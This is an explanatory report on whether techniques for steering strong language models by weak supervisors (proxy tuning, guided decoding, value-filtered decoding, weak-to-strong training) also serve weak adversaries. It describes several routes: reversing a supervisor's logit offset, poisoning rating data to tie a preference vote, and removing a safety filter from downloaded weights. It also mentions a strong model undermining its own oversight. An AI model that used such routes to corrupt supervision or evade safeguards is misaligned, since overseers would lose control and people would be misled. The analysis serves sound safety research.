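# Do methods that let weak supervisors steer strong AI models help weak adversaries equally?

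## What it means for steering to serve both sides equally

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The strongest models do better than most of their users at writing, programming and much technical work, so people who know less than the model have to direct it and judge its output. Researchers have developed several ways to do this. One is to shift the probabilities from which the model picks its words. Proxy tuning, for example, computes this shift from a pair of small models. Other methods train the strong model on a weaker model's labels, edit its internal state while it runs, or have strong models debate in front of a weaker judge.

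Most of this work is done for safety, by people who expect AI systems to become more capable than their overseers and want the overseers to stay in control. But a technique that lets one person with limited resources direct a very capable model might also work for others with limited resources, including people with harmful plans.

A clerk at a town housing office might use a strong model to write plain letters to tenants, with short sentences and the deadline at the top. A dishonest letting agent might pay for the same model and want long-winded letters with the deadline in the fourth paragraph, so that tenants miss it. The clerk is a *weak supervisor*, a person or model that is less capable than the model it is trying to direct and acts for that model's legitimate overseers (here, the housing office). The agent is a *weak adversary*, a party with similarly limited ability or resources who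 wants the strong model to serve a harmful end. Both want only a particular writing style from the model. A *steering channel* is any route by which they change the model's behaviour, whether prompts, output probabilities, activations, training data or weights.

"Legitimate" describes a party's standing, which doesn't prove that its intentions are good. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, worry most about governments and the companies that train the models, since these have the most control over how a model behaves. They call alignment methods, the techniques developers use to make models act as intended, "purpose-agnostic tools". In a different example, the housing office could be the party with bad intentions. But governments and large developers aren't weak, and the comparison here is between two parties roughly as weak as the clerk.

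### The parts of a model that people can steer

A model works on tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers, a vector. The description below follows *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). The model is a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector at every token position, so the vector is a running sum of the layers' outputs. These vectors are the model's *activations*, and they change with every prompt. The *weights*, which are the strengths of the connections inside the network, change only when somebody trains or edits the model. A change to the activations therefore lasts only as long as somebody keeps applying it, while a change to the weights persists.

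At the top of the stack the model turns the final activation into one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. This score is the *logit*. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities, in the form that *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) sets out:

`p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n))`

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability and n is the size of the vocabulary. The program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

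Suppose the model is partway through a letter and choosing among three words: "utilise" with a logit of 2, "use" with 1 and "employ" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The clerk, who likes plain words, adds 2 to the logit of "use", which raises its probability to 71%. The agent instead adds 2 to the logit of "utilise", which raises its probability to 94%. Both perform the same operation, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on which word they favour. A method is *target-neutral* if it works the same way whatever behaviour its user aims at.

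Their results still differ because the model was already more likely to write "utilise" than "use" before either of them steered it. To raise "use" to 94%, the clerk would have to add about 3.8, nearly twice what the agent added. So a target-neutral method can still serve two aims unequally when the model is already more inclined towards one of them.

Developers put some of those leanings there on purpose. After the initial training on huge amounts of text, they fine-tune the model, training it further on additional data to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. Part of this is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes the usual aim as a model that is helpful, honest and harmless, and notes that the three can conflict. Being helpful means following the user's wishes, but being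 harmless means withholding output that the developer regards as dangerous, even when it is true and the user wants it. Refusal training therefore makes a model deliberately less neutral, and a model trained this way might well decline if the letting agent said outright that he wanted to mislead his tenants.

### Open models, closed models and levels of access

A person's access to this machinery depends on how the developer releases the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, stresses that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. After release, the developer can no longer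 decide who gets access, monitor what they do or withdraw the model. This applies to capable models too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

Access to a model can range from a chat window to a full download, with several arrangements in between. Four *access levels*, defined by what a party can see or change, are enough to compare steering methods.

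| Access level | What the party can see or change | Steering channels this opens | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts going in, text coming out | Prompts; choosing among finished answers | Chat applications, ordinary programming interfaces |
| Output probabilities | Also the scores of candidate tokens, often only the top few | Adjusting or re-ranking the model's next words | Some hosting services |
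| Fine-tuning | The examples the model trains on, while the provider keeps the weights | Training data and labels | Fine-tuning services for some closed models |
| Full weights | Everything, including activations | All of them | Open-weight models; the developer's own staff |

The rows are a simplification. A fine-tuning service may not show any probabilities, for instance, so a row does not always include the access in the row above it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which is about outside testers, divides the same range of access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. It counts both custom fine-tuning and viewing activations as grey-box, and reserves white-box for the ability to inspect and change everything.

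Access to output probabilities is especially uneven. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), some providers return the highest-ranking logits and others return log-probabilities, each with its own cut-off. The choice between the two matters little, because a log-probability is the logit minus a constant shared by every token at that step, so the gap between "use" and "utilise" is the same. The cut-off can matter a great deal, because if the provider shows only the top five tokens and the plain word ranks eighth, the clerk has no score for it.

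### Three questions inside "equally"

A steering method could serve the clerk and the agent equally in at least three senses: both can use it, it takes both the same resources to use, and it works equally well for their different aims. A method can be equal in one of these senses but not in another.

Who can use a steering method depends mostly on the access it requires. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, anyone who can query a model can try to steer it with prompts, while training on feedback requires at least a fine-tuning service. For now, only a model's designers can change its internal representations, unless the weights are public. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which steers activations to reduce toxic language, concedes that its mechanism could be reversed, as with all activation steering. It adds that the method requires access to activations and so gives nobody new control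 over a closed model. That barrier doesn't apply to *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), which describes steering commercial models through queries alone. Its broader impacts statement calls this ability dual use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Both papers acknowledge possible misuse rather than measure it, but they agree that any barrier to hostile users comes from the access requirement, not the technique.

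The computing power and expertise needed to steer a model vary far more between methods than between users of one method. Ball and Hackemann rate filtering the data before a model's initial training as needing a very large amount of computing power and a high level of expertise. They rate fine-tuning as moderate to high on both. Controls applied while the model runs, such as standing instructions, need negligible to moderate computing power and low to moderate expertise. These ratings are the two researchers' judgements, made with developers and states in mind, but the ordering should hold for smaller parties too. Even when a model's weights are free, steering it can be expensive. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they conclude that the risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced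 malicious actors. The same expense would stop the clerk, because it excludes people who lack money whatever their intentions. It favours the well-meaning side only where that side has more money.

Whether a method works as well for both aims is the hardest of the three questions to settle, partly because the two sides may need different things from it. If a method produces the desired style in 30% of attempts, someone who needs one good result and can recognise it has about a 97% chance of getting it within ten attempts. Someone who needs ten letters in a row to come out right, with nobody checking, will almost never get them. Adversaries often need only one success, and published figures reflect this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* charts attacks that hide instructions in a model's input by whether any of ten attempts succeeds. But this advantage depends on the task, not on whether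 the user is malicious. A clerk who reads every draft can also discard the bad ones, and an agent who wants to send a thousand misleading letters unattended needs a reliable method.

### The symmetry argument

Behind the suspicion that steering methods help everyone alike lies an argument that is simple enough to write out.

1. A model's output depends on its weights, on the text it receives, and on any changes a party makes to its probabilities, activations or training. Call one complete set of such choices a move. Nothing else about the person making it enters the computation.
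2. A party's access level determines which moves are open to it. Its knowledge determines which of these it can find, and its resources determine which it can afford. Call what remains the party's menu.
3. Two parties with the same access, knowledge and resources have the same menu.
4. Whatever the clerk can send to the model, the agent can therefore send too, and the model will respond with the same probabilities to both.
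5. If one of them has an advantage, it must come from a difference in access, knowledge or resources, or from a difference in how well the shared menu suits their two aims.

Let M be the menu and V(m, g) be how well the result of move m serves goal g. The best a party can do is the largest value of V(m, g) over all m in M. The argument shows that both sides have the same M, but their maximums may still differ because their goals differ. For example, the menu may contain an excellent way to get plain letters but only poor ways to get misleading ones.

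A model can't reliably tell the clerk from the agent by how they write or what they say about themselves. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) explains that many requests fall in a grey zone where the harm depends on who is asking and for what purpose, and the wording doesn't establish either. A solicitor might want a long, formal letter with the background first, and so might the agent. Present safety systems infer the context mainly from what the user types, which a user can make up. A claim to work for the housing office is therefore one more item on the shared menu, but a credential that the provider has checked independently is not, because the agent cannot simply type one.

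In practice, the premises rarely hold, because supervisors inside a company usually have far more access than outsiders do. The resulting advantage comes from that access rather than from the steering method. If the company later publishes the weights, outsiders gain the same access and that part of the supervisors' advantage disappears, even though the method hasn't changed.

The argument also doesn't establish whether a method does more good than harm. If a method serves both sides equally, its effect on the world still depends on how many people are on each side, how much damage one misuse can do, and whether the same tool also helps potential victims protect themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses this as the offence-defence balance, the relative advantage of attackers and defenders in a field, and warns that even defensive AI research can shift it unpredictably.

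### Five places where an advantage could come from

The terms of the argument give five candidates. This report uses the list to sort the evidence. The items overlap, and the field does not use this classification.

- **Who has the interface.** The provider may let the clerk fine-tune the model while the agent gets only a chat window. This works for as long as the provider controls the only way in.
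- **Who holds a secret.** The model, or the software around it, may respond differently to someone with a password or a cryptographic key. The two parties can then have identical interfaces and still not have the same menu, since one of them lacks an input that works.
- **Who can pay.** Computing power, expertise and time all count as payment here. As with the largest open-weight models, the cost falls on both sides, and it favours the supervisor only if the supervisor is the richer party or can spread the expense over many users.
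- **Whether the model treats some aims differently.** Refusal training is the obvious case. The menu stays the same and the hostile aim becomes harder to reach with it. How much harder depends on whether the aim shows in the request, and in Wybitul's grey zone it often does not.
- **Whether the capability exists at all.** No steering channel can bring out knowledge that a model does not have and that the user cannot supply. Wybitul observes that removing knowledge takes no account of context, so honest users lose it along with everyone else. The supervisor comes out ahead only when the legitimate work can do without it.

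The first three differences change which steering methods are available, while refusal training and missing capabilities change what those methods can achieve. Only these last two could still favour the clerk over an agent with the same access, knowledge and money. If models that follow their users more faithfully also follow bad users more faithfully, a worry known as the alignment paradox, then even refusal training has to work against developers' other goals.

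### Directing a model and misleading its overseer

So far the agent has been giving the model his own instructions. He could instead interfere with how the clerk supervises it. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023), which predates the current generation of models, draws a useful distinction between a malicious user, who tries to get forbidden output for himself, and a malicious third party, whose data reaches a system that an honest user is running.

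Supervision by weak overseers is vulnerable to this kind of third party because it works by feeding judgements into a model. Ansh, writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes two general approaches. *Scalable oversight* strengthens the overseer, often with AI assistance, until it can judge the strong model's work. *Weak-to-strong training* trains the strong model on the overseer's imperfect labels and aims for it to generalise well from them anyway. Whoever supplies the evidence for scalable oversight or the labels for weak-to-strong training may be lying.

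Suppose the housing office fine-tunes its model on tenants' ratings of draft letters. Out of 100 honest tenants, 70 choose the plain draft and 30 choose the long-winded one by mistake. The plain draft wins, and it would still win if twice as many tenants took part and made mistakes at the same rate. Now the agent submits 40 ratings for the long-winded draft, and the vote is tied at 70 each. The tenants' mistakes didn't change the winner, but the agent erased the plain draft's lead because he deliberately made all his ratings favour the long-winded draft. A method that handles a supervisor's errors well may therefore still be vulnerable to an adversary.

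The symmetry argument does not cover this case, because the two parties are no longer in the same position. The agent needs no access to the model, only a way to add to data that the office trusts. The clerk decides which ratings count. She can ask for a tenancy number, compare the ratings with complaints received later, or discard a suspicious batch, and the agent can do none of this. Whether her control over the data outweighs his freedom to choose what he adds to it depends on the method.

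Ansh also considers a strong model that tries to undermine its own oversight. That is a serious problem, but the adversary there is the strong party, so evidence about it does not carry over to someone like the agent. The best-documented case of tampered inputs involves a state. Ball and Hackemann report that Western models censor themselves when users write in Simplified Chinese, because state control has shaped the training text available in that language. The developers need not have intended this or known about it. The state influenced those models without any access to them, but the case does not show whether a party of the agent's size could do something similar.

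## Steering a large model through its output probabilities

Adding 2 to the logit of "use" makes that word more likely at one point in a letter. A plain style takes hundreds of such adjustments, and the right ones depend on the sentence so far, so the clerk can't make them all by hand. She needs a program that calculates an adjustment for every token in the vocabulary before the large model writes each one. A pair of small language models can supply these adjustments.

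### Offsets from two small models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, combined three models. One is the large model they wanted to steer. The second, the *expert*, is a model they fine-tuned on text with the property they wanted, and the third, the *anti-expert*, is one they fine-tuned on text with the opposite property. All three read the text so far and produce a logit for every possible next token. The program then adjusts the large model's logits:

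`steered logits = large + α × (expert − anti-expert)`

The number α sets the strength of the steering. *Proxy tuning*, which Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, put forward three years later, uses the same equation with a particular pair. The expert is a small model after fine-tuning, and the anti-expert is the same small model before it:

`steered logits = large + α × (small tuned − small untuned)`

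If someone fine-tuned the large model directly, its new logits would equal its old logits plus whatever the fine-tuning changed. Finding that change would require doing the training, which takes a lot of compute, so proxy tuning uses the change in the small model's logits instead. Where fine-tuning did not change the small model's logits, the difference is zero and the large model's logits stay the same.

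Suppose the clerk fine-tunes a small model on plain letters. Training changes its logits for "utilise", "use" and "employ" from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 3, 0), an offset of (0, 2, 0). The large model's logits are still (2, 1, 0).

| | "utilise" | "use" | "employ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Offset added (α = 1) | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Offset subtracted (α = −1) | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

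The bottom row shows what the letting agent gets if he borrows the clerk's two models and subtracts her offset instead of adding it. He doesn't have to train anything. But subtracting the offset only pushes the model away from "use", which is why "employ" gains a little too. This gives him wording that isn't plain, but it won't move the deadline to the fourth paragraph. To do that, he would have to fine-tune a small model of his own on letters that bury the deadline, which would take him about as much work as the plain letters took her.

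This kind of steering can take little data and computation. In one test, Liu and colleagues trained the DExperts pair on about 650 toxic comments and a matching amount of non-toxic text, which took roughly three minutes on one graphics processor. The pair reduced toxic language in GPT-2, a 2019 model, about as much as the best earlier method the researchers compared.

Softmax turns addition of logits into multiplication of probabilities, so the equation multiplies each token's probability by (expert probability ÷ anti-expert probability)^α and then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, an offset of 2 multiplies the odds of "use" against "utilise" by e², about 7.4. The effect on the probability itself depends on its starting value, as *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) notes about its learned fixed offsets. If the sentence so far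 had led the large model to give "utilise" a logit of 5 instead of 2, the clerk's offset would have raised "use" from about 2% to 12%, and "utilise" would still have been chosen most of the time.

A stronger offset would fix that but could force in words that don't fit. DExperts guards against this by discarding every token outside the large model's top choices before it applies the offset, so the offset can't promote a very unlikely word. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) also adjusts only the top candidates, and it tests different offset strengths on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. An offset of 1.0 was too weak to override the model's context-based predictions. At 2.0 and above, the model began to pick words typical of the target style but less apt in the sentence. The recommended setting is 1.5.

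### What a 7-billion-parameter pair could do

Liu and colleagues obtained the original proxy-tuning results with Llama 2, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2023 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used the 7B chat model and its untuned version to steer the untuned 13B and 70B models. Meta had also released chat versions of the two larger models, so the researchers could measure how much of the gap between untuned and directly tuned models the small pair closed. Averaged over five measures, it closed 91.1% of the gap at 13B and 88.1% at 70B.

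Results varied widely around the average. On open-ended instructions, steering raised the 70B model's win rate from 3.7% to 88.0%, compared with 90.4% for direct tuning. On school arithmetic problems, its score rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for direct tuning, so steering closed only about half the gap. With a pair specialised in programming, steering raised the 70B model's score on one coding test from 62.0% to 70.7%, while direct tuning reached 89.2%. The steered 13B model did worse on that test than the small programming model alone. On truthfulness, however, the steered models slightly beat the directly tuned ones. The researchers take this as a sign that leaving the weights alone may preserve knowledge that fine-tuning damages.

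Many of the words the pair promoted were stylistic, such as "Here", "Additionally", and "common" in the phrase "is a common myth". In the arithmetic answers, steering had more influence on the left side of each equation, where the model sets up the reasoning, than on the right, where only one number is correct. This fits the view that instruction tuning mainly changes style and reasoning and adds little knowledge. The clerk and the agent both want a particular style, and changing style is what proxy tuning does best.

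In one experiment, Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5, a closed model whose provider returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens and did not let users continue a partly written answer. They could steer only one token, so they used multiple-choice questions about recent news. After they trained the small expert on news articles, steering raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, though the expert alone scored only 37.2%. The researchers had retrieved those articles by searching for the test questions, which favoured the method, but the small model still supplied something that GPT-3.5 lacked.

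The method requires running three models for every token. By parameter count alone, two 7B models add about a fifth to the work of running a 70B model and roughly double the work of running a 13B one. The relative overhead therefore shrinks as the size gap between the steering models and the steered model grows.

### Decoding towards a reward

A pair of small models is one way to tell a program what kind of text its user wants. *Guided decoding* is the general case: a separate scoring model rates the text, and the program uses the ratings to choose the output step by step. Write r(x, y) for the score, or reward, of a response y to a prompt x. Chasing the highest reward alone tends to produce text that exploits the scorer's mistakes, so these methods also charge for drifting from the original model, π_ref. They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the steered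 model π gives every response the same probability as the original and grows as the two diverge. The aim is to find the π that maximises

`average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)`

where β sets the price of drift. The solution is

`π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)`

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is to make it zero by setting π equal to π*.

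The derivation allows any reward r for which Z is finite. Suppose the large model writes a plain letter 30% of the time and a long-winded one 70% of the time, and β is 0.5. If the clerk gives plain letters a reward of 1 and long-winded ones 0, the formula raises the plain share to 76%. If the agent reverses the rewards, it raises the long-winded share to about 95%. The two results differ only because the model started at 30% and 70%.

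The same algebra also covers proxy tuning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Search* that the logarithm of the ratio between any tuned model's probabilities and those of its untuned version defines a reward. This reward can be computed from two small models and used to steer a third, larger one. They add that the tuned model need not have been trained on human preferences.

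Computing π* exactly would mean scoring every possible response, and there are far too many. Practical methods avoid this in different ways.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a "prefix scorer" to estimate, from an unfinished response, the reward the finished response will earn. The program can use these estimates to reweight the candidates for each next token, or it can have the large model write K short continuations, keep the one with the highest estimate, and repeat. In an experiment that rewarded only length, choosing among 6 continuations at a time lengthened replies about as much as choosing among 50 complete ones. In another, the researchers penalised length because steering for helpfulness had been making replies longer. The scorers also worked on larger models from the same family without retraining.

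These methods worked less well when the aim was hard to score. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the prefix scorers agreed with human preferences on about 63% of test pairs, and controlled decoding did worse than picking the best of several complete answers. Success depended on how measurable the aim was. That favors neither the clerk nor the agent, because a short program can check whether the deadline is in the first line or the fourth paragraph.

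*Decoding-time realignment* works with a model that has already had its preference training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, mix the logits of the model before and after that training:

`steered logits = (1 − λ) × before + λ × after`

Setting λ to 0 gives the earlier model, and setting it to 1 gives the later one. Values above 1 extend the change beyond what training produced, and the text eventually loses coherence as λ increases. The right-hand side can be rewritten as before + λ × (after − before), which is the DExperts equation. In the reward formula, changing λ amounts to replacing β with β/λ, so a developer can try many effective values of β after a single training run. The match is approximate because the program rescales probabilities at each token rather than once for the whole response.

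*Weak-to-strong search* selects among the large model's outputs without changing its probabilities. The large model writes several continuations of a few tokens each, the small pair scores them by its log-probability ratio, and the program keeps the best and repeats the process. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a pair of 7B models raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct against a GPT-4 model from 34.4% to 37.9%, and that of a GPT-3.5 model from 16.0% to 20.1%. The tuned small model won only about 10% by itself. On the simple task of making film reviews positive, adjusting individual tokens did slightly better than the search when the researchers chose the strength of the adjustment carefully. The search did better at summaries, which need changes to whole phrases.

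These methods date from 2024 or earlier. *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer variant, based on the observation that most of the difficulty lies at the start of a response. A tuned 3B model writes the opening, and a large untuned model takes over once it assigns an average probability of at least 0.8 to six consecutive tokens of the small model's draft. On an instruction-following test that corrects for length, this raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 2.5% to 23.7% and Gemma-2-27B's from 3.3% to 23.3%, with no loss on arithmetic or programming. In tests of thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 on Llama-3-70B, higher thresholds gave higher instruction-following scores but also left more of the response to the small model, so some of the improvement may be the small model's own writing.

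| Method | What carries the user's aim | Access to the large model | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy tuning | Small tuned and untuned models | Output probabilities | Two small models at every token |
| Controlled decoding by token | Prefix scorer | Output probabilities | Training the scorer; scoring candidate tokens |
| Controlled decoding by block | Prefix scorer | Text, if the interface continues partial answers | Training the scorer; K continuations for each one kept |
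| Decoding-time realignment | Earlier preference training | Output probabilities of two versions | Double the decoding time and memory |
| Weak-to-strong search | Small tuned and untuned models | Text, if the interface continues partial answers | Several continuations per step, plus scoring |
| Weak-to-strong decoding | Opening by a small tuned model | Probabilities of the draft's tokens | Training the small model; checking its draft |

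### Pairs from another model family

Proxy tuning adds logits token by token, so in its original form all three models had to divide text the same way. If one model treats "utilise" as a single token and another splits it into "util" and "ise", their logits don't correspond to the same tokens and can't be added directly. Users therefore needed a pair of small models that shared the large model's vocabulary.

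Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, removed this restriction with a method first released in 2025. Computers store text as bytes, and an unaccented English letter takes up one byte. Their program finds every valid sequence of tokens that covers the text so far, including sequences whose last token runs past the end of that text. It groups these sequences by the byte that comes next and sums the probabilities in each group, which gives a probability for each possible next byte. Since bytes are the same for every model, the program can then do the proxy-tuning arithmetic with bytes instead of tokens.

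The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B with a pair of OLMo 2 models from a different developer, each with about 1 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 55.3% to 76.6% on the arithmetic problems and from 27.8% to 59.5% on a broad knowledge test. The small tuned model alone scored 51.9% and 35.2%. The combination outperformed both the large model and the small tuned model on each test, which mostly did not happen in the older programming experiment.

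Generating text byte by byte is slower than generating it token by token. A token averaged about 4.5 characters in the researchers' English sample, so the byte method takes several times as many steps. But a single pair of small models can then steer large models from many families, including ones the pair's makers never considered. The clerk can apply a pair that someone else has published to whichever large model the housing office uses. The agent can do the same if he can get that model's probabilities. Mismatched vocabularies had inconvenienced both of them, though nobody had intended the mismatch as a safeguard.

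### Changing as little as possible

Studies from 2026 examine more closely how steering affects the rest of the output. A large offset can produce the intended change and still spoil a letter in ways that the scorer doesn't measure.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, adjust the last activation before the large model computes its logits, so the effect is again an offset for every token. They generate a batch of responses, score them, shift the adjustment towards whatever scored well, and repeat. They also apply a penalty to each shift based on how much it disturbs the model's probabilities. The penalty is half the variance of the logit offset, weighted by the model's starting probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit incurs no penalty, since softmax cancels it. For small offsets the penalty closely approximates the KL divergence,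 though the approximation can fail for large ones.

On 100 prompts with a 1.2B model, the method earned an average reward of 9.60 with a measured drift of 47.5. Without the penalty, the reward was 9.31 and the drift 162.2. Picking the best of 256 ordinary responses scored 8.89. Across four models of 1B to 14B parameters, the researchers report the best average reward in six of seven comparisons, including one tie with picking the best of many responses. For general writing, the same scorer guided the steering and graded the results, so it is hard to know whether readers would agree with its scores. The method also needs access to the model's internals and 256 to 1,024 complete responses for each prompt, which is a lot of computing for a single piece of writing.

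In the three-word example, a penalty on drift hinders the clerk more than the agent. Raising "utilise" to 94% produces a KL divergence of about 0.21, while raising "use" to 94% produces about 1.10. Under the same limit on drift, the agent therefore gets much closer to his aim than the clerk does to hers. The penalty preserves the model's existing leanings, so it helps supervisors where developers have made those leanings good. But whoever runs the program also sets the strength of the penalty, and can lower it.

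Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, intervene only when a response seems at risk of becoming unsafe. They train a classifier on the large model's activations to estimate, after each candidate token, the probability that the finished response will be safe. The program keeps the token if the estimate is at least a threshold c, and otherwise draws another from the large model. If all the candidates in a batch fall below c, it uses the one with the highest estimate.

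With this rule, the researchers can bound how often the filter disturbs safe responses. Let p be the probability that the unfiltered model gives a safe response to a prompt, and let c be the threshold. With a perfect classifier, the filter disturbs at most a share c/(1 − c) times the average of (1 − p)/p of safe responses. If p is 90% for every prompt, that is at most about 11% of safe responses at a threshold of 0.5 and about 3% at a threshold of 0.2. Real classifiers make errors, so the researchers set the threshold using a held-out set of safe responses.

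In one comparison on three sets of prompts, value-filtered decoding produced harmless responses 92.5% to 93.5% of the time, compared with 79.5% to 90.5% for controlled decoding and 76% to 86% for the unsteered model. When the researchers added random errors to the classifier's estimates, their filter still did better in nearly every case. The same language model supplied the safety labels for training and judged the results, which may inflate the scores of all the methods that used those labels.

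Although the researchers aimed at safety, their proof needs only a yes-or-no score for a finished response. The criterion could be that the deadline is in the first line, or that it is not. In practice, unlike proxy tuning, the filter can only choose among tokens that the large model proposes, so it is better suited to keeping something out of the text than to bringing something rare into it. Supervisors often want to keep things out, but so could an agent who doesn't want his letters to mention a tenant's right to appeal.

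Who controls the program matters more. If the housing office runs the filter on its own server, people who send requests to that server can't switch it off. But someone who has downloaded the weights can run his own decoding program and leave the filter out.

### Testing the symmetry

The DExperts experiments tested fairly directly whether one pair of models steers equally well in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one model on about 4,000 positive film reviews and another on about 4,000 negative ones. They then steered GPT-2 with α at +3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text. On prompts that GPT-2 continued positively about half the time, steering produced the intended sentiment in 94% of cases for positive text and 96% for negative text. Fluency also fell by nearly the same amount in both directions, as measured by how improbable the text was under a larger model.

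Positive and negative steering did not work equally well on prompts that already leaned strongly one way, even with the same formula, pair and strength. Positive steering succeeded 36% of the time on prompts that GPT-2 almost always continued negatively, while negative steering succeeded 64% of the time on prompts that it almost always continued positively. The cause might be GPT-2's tendencies, the choice of prompts or the classifier that graded the text, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Negative film reviews also aren't a misuse, so the result is no evidence that hostile aims are easier to steer toward.

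The formulas themselves are target-neutral, and published work has turned the same arithmetic against models' safeguards.

Weak supervisors and weak adversaries can still differ in their access to the model. Proxy tuning and token-by-token controlled decoding need output probabilities, so they lose most of their power when a provider returns only text or a few top scores. Methods that select among pieces of text remain available under that restriction. Weak-to-strong search needs an interface that will continue a partial answer, but choosing the best of several complete answers doesn't require this feature.

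Selection is also limited, because it can only find what the model sometimes writes. If the model produces the wanted kind of letter once in 10,000 attempts, picking the best of 16 will find one about 0.16% of the time. An offset on a full set of logits is less constrained, because softmax gives every token some probability and a large enough offset can make any token the most likely. In their proxy-tuning experiments, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the small expert on arithmetic solutions that mark the final answer with four hash signs. The steered large models then used the same marker more than 99.7% of the time, though untuned models hardly ever would. So these methods are only sometimes limited to what the large model already finds reasonably likely. The limit applies when the program discards unlikely tokens first, when the provider shows only the top few, or when the program selects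 among finished pieces of text.

Offsets can control the format of a model's output more easily than its substance. An offset can make an improbable word appear, but a correct argument or a working program requires a long run of good choices, and either the large model or the small pair must be able to make them. On programming tasks, the pair closed only about a third of the gap for the 70B model, which suggests how much can be missing. Neither the clerk nor the agent has this problem, since any large model can write both short and long sentences. The problem would matter to someone who wanted specialised knowledge that the developer had filtered out of the training data.

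## Training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels

Proxy tuning requires running extra models beside the large one. Someone who can fine-tune the large model itself doesn't need them, but fine-tuning requires labelled examples, and a weak supervisor will get many of the labels wrong.

Suppose an experienced caseworker has marked 500 draft letters as clear or unclear and has no time to mark 20,000 more. A clerk fine-tunes a small model on the 500, uses it to label the rest, and fine-tunes a large model on those labels. This is *weak-to-strong training*. The large model might copy the small model's mistakes, or it might learn what the caseworker meant by "clear" and outperform the small model.

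### How much of the gap a student recovers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran this procedure at OpenAI. They wanted to study a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves, and they put a small model in the people's place. Each experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on correct labels.
2. Have the teacher label examples it has not seen.
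3. Fine-tune a strong model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the strong model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

They summarised each result as the *performance gap recovered*:

`gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)`

If the teacher marks 60% of test letters correctly, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6 of the gap. A student that copied its teacher exactly would score 0. Computing this figure requires enough correct labels to train the ceiling model, which a real weak supervisor doesn't have, so the measure is meant for experiments. The experimenter decides what counts as correct, so the letting agent can follow the same four steps if he has 500 drafts marked by how well they hide the deadline.

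The students came from the GPT-4 family, and the results are now history. They varied a great deal by task.

| Task | What the student predicts | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | One of two answers | Over 20% even with very weak teachers; often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence term in the training loss |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near zero with the smallest teachers; over 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
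| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training on the replies first, without the preferences |

Reward modelling is the closest of the three tasks to what the clerk does with tenants' ratings, and it had the worst results. The extra training on unlabelled replies added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points but left most of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to models much more capable than people. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that a gap between weakly supervised students and models trained on correct labels has persisted in later work. It tries to narrow this gap by using a model's internal activations to judge which weak labels to trust.

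Prompting can sometimes replace fine-tuning. In one comparison, Burns and colleagues put five weakly labelled examples in the prompt, and for the largest students this worked about as well as plain fine-tuning or better. On simple tasks, then, a weak party who can only chat with a model may do nearly as well as one who can fine-tune it. But many of the tasks tested had probably appeared in some form in the pretraining text, which would have made prompting look better than it is.

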